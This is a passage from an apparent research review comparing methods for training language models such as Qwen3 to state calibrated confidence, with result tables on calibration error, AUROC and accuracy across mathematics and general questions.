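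*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-14B still stated an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.93 after 437 steps of training with a Brier-style reward. Supervised training from the same checkpoint, with a probe's estimates as targets, reduced ECE to 0.031. The researchers did little tuning of the reward training, but the two results show that a calibration reward can fail even when the model has a good internal signal.

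#### Widening the range first

Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, which uses supervised training to widen the model's range of reported confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target that, as in DCPO, gives equal weight to the response's own correctness and the question's success rate. The researchers then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state the target after every response, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

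They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of more general questions:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, general | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
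| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

Starting training with CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, on both groups of questions, and raised average accuracy by more than a point. On general questions, AUROC rose by 0.008 to 0.046.

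The narrow starting range seems to make AUROC harder to improve, but not impossible. During RLCR training, ECE fell without an increase in AUROC, as the theory predicts. But in the final tests, RLCR's AUROC on mathematics was 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the starting model. Results from another method, C3RL, fit the theory better. C3RL reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.281, while AUROC fell to 0.684.

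On general questions, CalibSFT on its own cut ECE by almost half, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had learned to be less confident without getting better at recognizing which of those questions it could answer, so lowering ECE is not enough to repair its sense of what it knows.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* describes training a model to state its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it answers. The target for the first number is the model's success rate across attempts at the question, and the target for the second is whether that answer is right.

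When the researchers trained both numbers together, the first collapsed onto a few values and never recovered. Every attempt in a group has the same target for that number, so if the model states similar values each time, the rewards barely differ and provide little signal for the update. The researchers therefore trained the first number alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and the first 100 of 500 in a 30-billion-parameter model.

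They trained on 30,000 mathematics problems and also compared other methods from the same starting checkpoints, which had learned only the required format. Results for the confidence stated after the answer were:

| Model and training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, format only | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.763 |
| 7B, correctness rewards | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.674 |
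| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.814 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| 30B, format only | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.597 |
| 30B, correctness rewards | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.509 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.857 |

Correctness rewards clearly harmed stated confidence in this experiment, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B. The 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.674, while its accuracy on TriviaQA rose only from 62.9% to 64.5%, so a change in which questions it got wrong probably can't explain much of the fall.

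The confidence training also transferred well to trivia. The 30-billion-parameter model's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.597 to 0.857, although all its calibration training was on mathematics. Math problems couldn't have taught it which trivia it knew, so it must already have had useful information about this, even if some of it was only a sense of how obscure a question looked. But CALIBER started from the format-trained checkpoint, so the result can't show that the model trained only for correctness kept the same information.

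Swapping the two targets increased ECE for both models on all three sets of non-mathematics questions, but slightly lowered it for the 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems (from 0.028 to 0.024). The researchers chose checkpoints using these same mathematics problems, so small differences on them mean little.

A low ECE again did not guarantee useful confidence. On mathematics with the larger model, a version of an earlier method that elicits confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, almost identical to CALIBER's. But its AUROC was 0.508, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

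### Training confidence after the reward stage

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, recommend supervised training after reinforcement learning. They measured confidence from the model's probabilities instead of from numbers it stated. For classification tasks, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all valid labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

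They made three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained them on the same questions from seven tasks, including trivia, common sense and mathematics. The questions also came in versions that asked the model to judge its own answer. For the copy with supervised training, they used self-distillation on the open questions, in which the model writes its own solutions and then learns from the correct ones. This keeps its style of reasoning intact. Training on the original GSM8K solutions reduced accuracy on that set from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. The averages over all seven tasks were:

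| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised, with self-distillation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training also made the confidence scores more useful for decisions. In one test, the model looked up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. In the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%.

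This is weak evidence about whether a signal survives training with correctness rewards. The starting model already had an AUROC of 0.806, so it had no severe loss to repair. Xie and colleagues assume that its earlier training ended with GRPO, but Qwen's technical report describes the smaller Qwen3 models as learning from the outputs of larger ones. They also didn't apply the supervised training to the copy they had trained with GRPO themselves. The supervised training covered all seven test tasks, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to new tasks.

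ReDoubt, a method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, is closer to a real repair. It takes a model already trained with correctness rewards and trains only its confidence. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.732 after correctness rewards to 0.811. On general questions, it rose from 0.642 to 0.699, above the model's 0.657 before either kind of training, while accuracy stayed about the same. Training on mathematics after the reward stage therefore also made the model's confidence a better guide to which of its answers were correct in other subjects. But this model's AUROC had barely changed under correctness rewards, so the result doesn't show that a large loss can be reversed.

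The DCPO researchers also tried training confidence after GRPO, apparently for 80 more steps with only a Brier-style reward. ECE was 0.223, compared with 0.372 after GRPO alone and 0.128 with DCPO. Accuracy was 56.3%, about a point lower than the GRPO model's when that model had to state its confidence. They don't report AUROC for this version, so ECE could have fallen mostly because the model became less confident in general.

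### Costs in accuracy and limits of transfer

The cost of training confidence varied more between studies than the gradient-conflict argument would suggest:

| Study and test | Correctness rewards only | RLCR | The study's other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% (DCPO) |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% (DCPO) |
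| *CALIBER*, 30B, mathematics | 83.3% | 82.6% | 81.7% (CALIBER) |
| *CALIBER*, 30B, science questions | 59.9% | 42.8% | 58.0% (CALIBER) |

Part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy in the first row comes from the response format. The model trained only for correctness scored 60.4% when it just had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, which is less than a point above RLCR's score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, both methods were slightly more accurate than training with correctness rewards alone. The large loss on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, shows that a method can look harmless on its training subject and still reduce accuracy elsewhere.

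In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that changing the weight on a Brier penalty mostly traded accuracy against ECE. Their alternative attaches a probe to the model and rewards a wider gap between the probe's confidence at points in the reasoning that usually lead to a right answer and its confidence at points that don't. A model trained this way, mainly on mathematics, kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy and also had the lowest calibration error on code and science questions. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) reports improving both accuracy and calibration, so better calibration doesn't seem to require losing accuracy.

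Calibration transferred less reliably than accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DCPO's ECE was 0.122 on mathematics but 0.324 on general questions, and widening the starting range reduced the ECE on general questions only to 0.173. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, CALIBER's 7-billion-parameter model got 5% right but stated an average confidence of roughly 35%. Its AUROC was 0.669, so its confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.
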